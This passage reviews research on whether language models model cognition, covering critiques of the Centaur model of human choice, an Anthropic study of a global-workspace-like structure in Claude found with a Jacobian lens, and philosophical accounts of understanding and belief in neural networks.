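Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments, and it also did better in new ones. But the comparison favours Centaur, because it could adapt to a person's earlier choices, whereas each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody. In addition, the specialised model used in the three-option task came from a two-option experiment. It scored barely above the 33% expected from guessing, which is weak evidence of how well a theory designed for three options would do.

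Because many people repeat their choices, a model can also predict someone's next choice from the previous ones without understanding the task. Binz and colleagues partly addressed this problem by having Centaur play some games alone, using its own choices as the history. In one game it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In another, its simulated players showed the same mixture of strategies as real ones. A stricter test would keep a person's history but change the instructions so that a sensible player would choose differently. If Centaur's predictions stayed the same, it would be extrapolating from the person's habits.

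The claimed match with the brain comes from scans of 94 people playing one of the games. The researchers used each model's activations to predict activity in each brain region, and Centaur's predicted it better than Llama's. In a second dataset, from five people reading sentences, fine-tuning improved the correlation by only 0.007, and the gain wasn't statistically significant in any single layer.

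This method is a probe with brain activity as its target, so it has the usual limits of a probe. The model and the brain carry some of the same information, perhaps about the last reward or the next choice, but they may process it differently.

Two papers object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it specifies no mechanisms. It adds that Centaur could probably learn any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that comparing outputs can't distinguish a thinking system from an unthinking one that behaves the same way. It also accuses Centaur's makers of assuming, without defending it, the functionalist view that what matters for a mind is what its states do, not what they are made of.

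The stronger objection is that the mechanism is missing. Even functionalists care how a system's internal states interact, and matching outputs doesn't show that. Binz and colleagues partly concede the point, since they describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step and suggest examining its internals with sparse autoencoders.

They also give an example of how a model that explains nothing can help to find an explanation. People had to choose between two products, each rated good (1) or bad (0) by four experts, listed here from most to least reliable:

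| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Another LLM, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties, which means they should choose B. This rule predicted choices better than the theories in the original study, but worse than Centaur. The researchers found that, in some choices only Centaur predicted correctly, people preferred a product like A. They replaced the strict order with a weighted average of the two strategies, and this short formula fitted the data as well as Centaur did. The explanation is the formula, which a person can read, and it would have been harder to find without Centaur.

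### Does Claude have a workspace?

Theories of how the mind is organised offer another way to compare LLMs with people. Global workspace theory, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars, holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly without our awareness. In this theory, we become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports a similar division in Claude models. The paper covers only whether information is available for report and reasoning, and takes no position on whether models have experiences.

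The researchers looked for the workspace with the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector at position $t$. The derivative measures how a small change there would affect the last layer at the same position or a later one, $t'$. Averaging over a thousand texts leaves the typical effect. Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step then gives a ranking of the words that the vector tends to make the model say, immediately or later on.

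When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, such swaps produced the intended answer to 70% of 50 similar questions.

The "Texas" features didn't show whether a model uses one representation of a place to answer different questions. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in several prompts, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger edit. They worked best for countries. The model can therefore use one representation for several purposes, but this doesn't show that it has a map, because it could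 use the same representation of China to look up each of the three facts separately.

Other tasks didn't depend on the workspace. When "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in the workspace, the model said a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish. Removing the strongest workspace contents reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely reduced it on simple tasks, such as judging whether a text was positive. People similarly follow the grammar of their native language without being able to state its rules.

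*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, calls the finding a landmark. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the modern version of the theory, so they have a stake in it, but they also list important differences between the model and the brain. Feedback loops keep a thought active in the brain, whereas information passes through a transformer's layers only once per token. People can hold three or four items in working memory, while the lens finds about 25 active words at a time in the model, perhaps representing six separate ideas. The model can also look back at anything earlier in the text.

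In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accept that some of Claude's representations are especially available for reasoning and report, but doubt that the evidence shows a single workspace. The lens selects representations that influence later words, so their widespread effects are unsurprising. These representations might also enter and leave by unrelated mechanisms. The Anthropic paper also acknowledges that the lens, like a set of labelled neurons, lists concepts without showing how the model connects them.

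### Do limits make people think abstractly?

Mitchell suggests that people form abstract models because, unlike a large network, they lack the memory and energy for enormous numbers of special rules. Two findings count against the simplest version of this conjecture, in which a learner looks for general rules only when it runs out of capacity. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, recounts that theorists once expected networks with more weights than training examples to memorise the examples and do badly on new ones. In 2017, however, researchers found that networks large enough to memorise completely random labels still did well on new examples of real data. Beckmann and Queloz describe the second finding, "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training data, then suddenly starts to solve new cases. Its internal complexity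 typically falls at that point, although the network stays the same size.

Neither finding refutes the conjecture. A network can do well on new cases with a large collection of rules, as Othello-GPT does. Grokking experiments also often penalise large weights during training, which is a kind of limit. Researchers in the 1970s estimated that chess masters recognise tens of thousands of patterns, so people also build up special rules when they practise enough. Language models and people may differ only in degree.

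Researchers could test this directly by training Othello networks of different sizes to the same accuracy, some with a penalty for every neuron they use. They would then count the rules in each network and measure how quickly it learned a variant of the game. If Mitchell is right, the restricted networks should have fewer and broader rules and adapt faster. If they only made more mistakes, something else would have to explain human abstraction, such as evolution or acting in the world.

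The conjecture could also be tested on people. Two groups could learn an unfamiliar game, one from memory and the other with a searchable list of every pattern it had seen. If the conjecture is right, the group with the list should be slower to discover the general rule, and worse at a new version of the game when it no longer has the list.

### Understanding, representing and believing

Whether many narrow rules can add up to understanding depends partly on what "understanding" means. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three grades of understanding, each involving a different kind of connection. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing. For example, one feature in a language model responds to the word "eye" in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley face and to the lines of code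 that draw an eye. A second grade connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and a third connects facts into general principles.

They require more than a correlation even for the first grade. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should respond to the bridge however a text describes it, respond less to other bridges, and affect what the model does. Since one model can use a general rule for one task and a crude shortcut for another, they recommend asking which mechanism handles a given task rather than judging LLMs as a whole. This mix of mechanisms also explains how a model can be both impressive and unreliable.

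Freeborn proposes a definition of understanding for both people and machines. A system understands some property of a target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, is stably connected to the target and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if its description is shorter than a list of the data and helps predict the data better than chance. The stored list of tic-tac-toe games would not meet this definition because it compresses nothing.

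Freeborn argues that, by this standard, neural networks often understand things, but in a fractured way. In one demonstration, a network with 697 weights learned the shape of a hilly landscape that Freeborn had defined with cosines and exponentials. Its version was close, but consisted of many flat pieces joined at the edges, and no part corresponded to a cosine. Freeborn hypothesizes that larger networks also have knowledge that works locally, but doesn't match the natural variables of the subject and has few principles to unify it.

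Othello-GPT only partly fits the hypothesis, because its rules are local but its internal representation of the board matches the real board square by square. Freeborn leaves LLMs to be discussed separately because people often confuse two questions about them: whether a model understands language, and whether understanding language gives it a model of the world.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein point out that a network's training task reveals little about how it performs that task. In 2024 they argued that LLMs meet the main conditions that several philosophical theories set for having internal representations. They found the evidence inconclusive on whether LLMs also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Much of the evidence from probes and interventions concerns only internal representations.

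The AI researcher Murray Shanahan urges caution with words such as "knows" and "believes". He says that when a model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", it has, strictly speaking, answered a question about which words are likely to come next. People also use "knows" and "believes" for someone who can check a claim against the world and change their mind. Shanahan accepts the words as shorthand, as long as nobody uses them to draw conclusions that the mechanism doesn't support.

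Saying that a model "believes" something is shorthand, and how much it tells us depends on what researchers have tested. "The taxi model believes it is at this corner" can mean that the direction for that corner is active, and that replacing it with the direction for another corner changes the model's next turn. "Centaur believes the left-hand slot machine pays more" so far means only that Centaur predicts a person would choose that machine.
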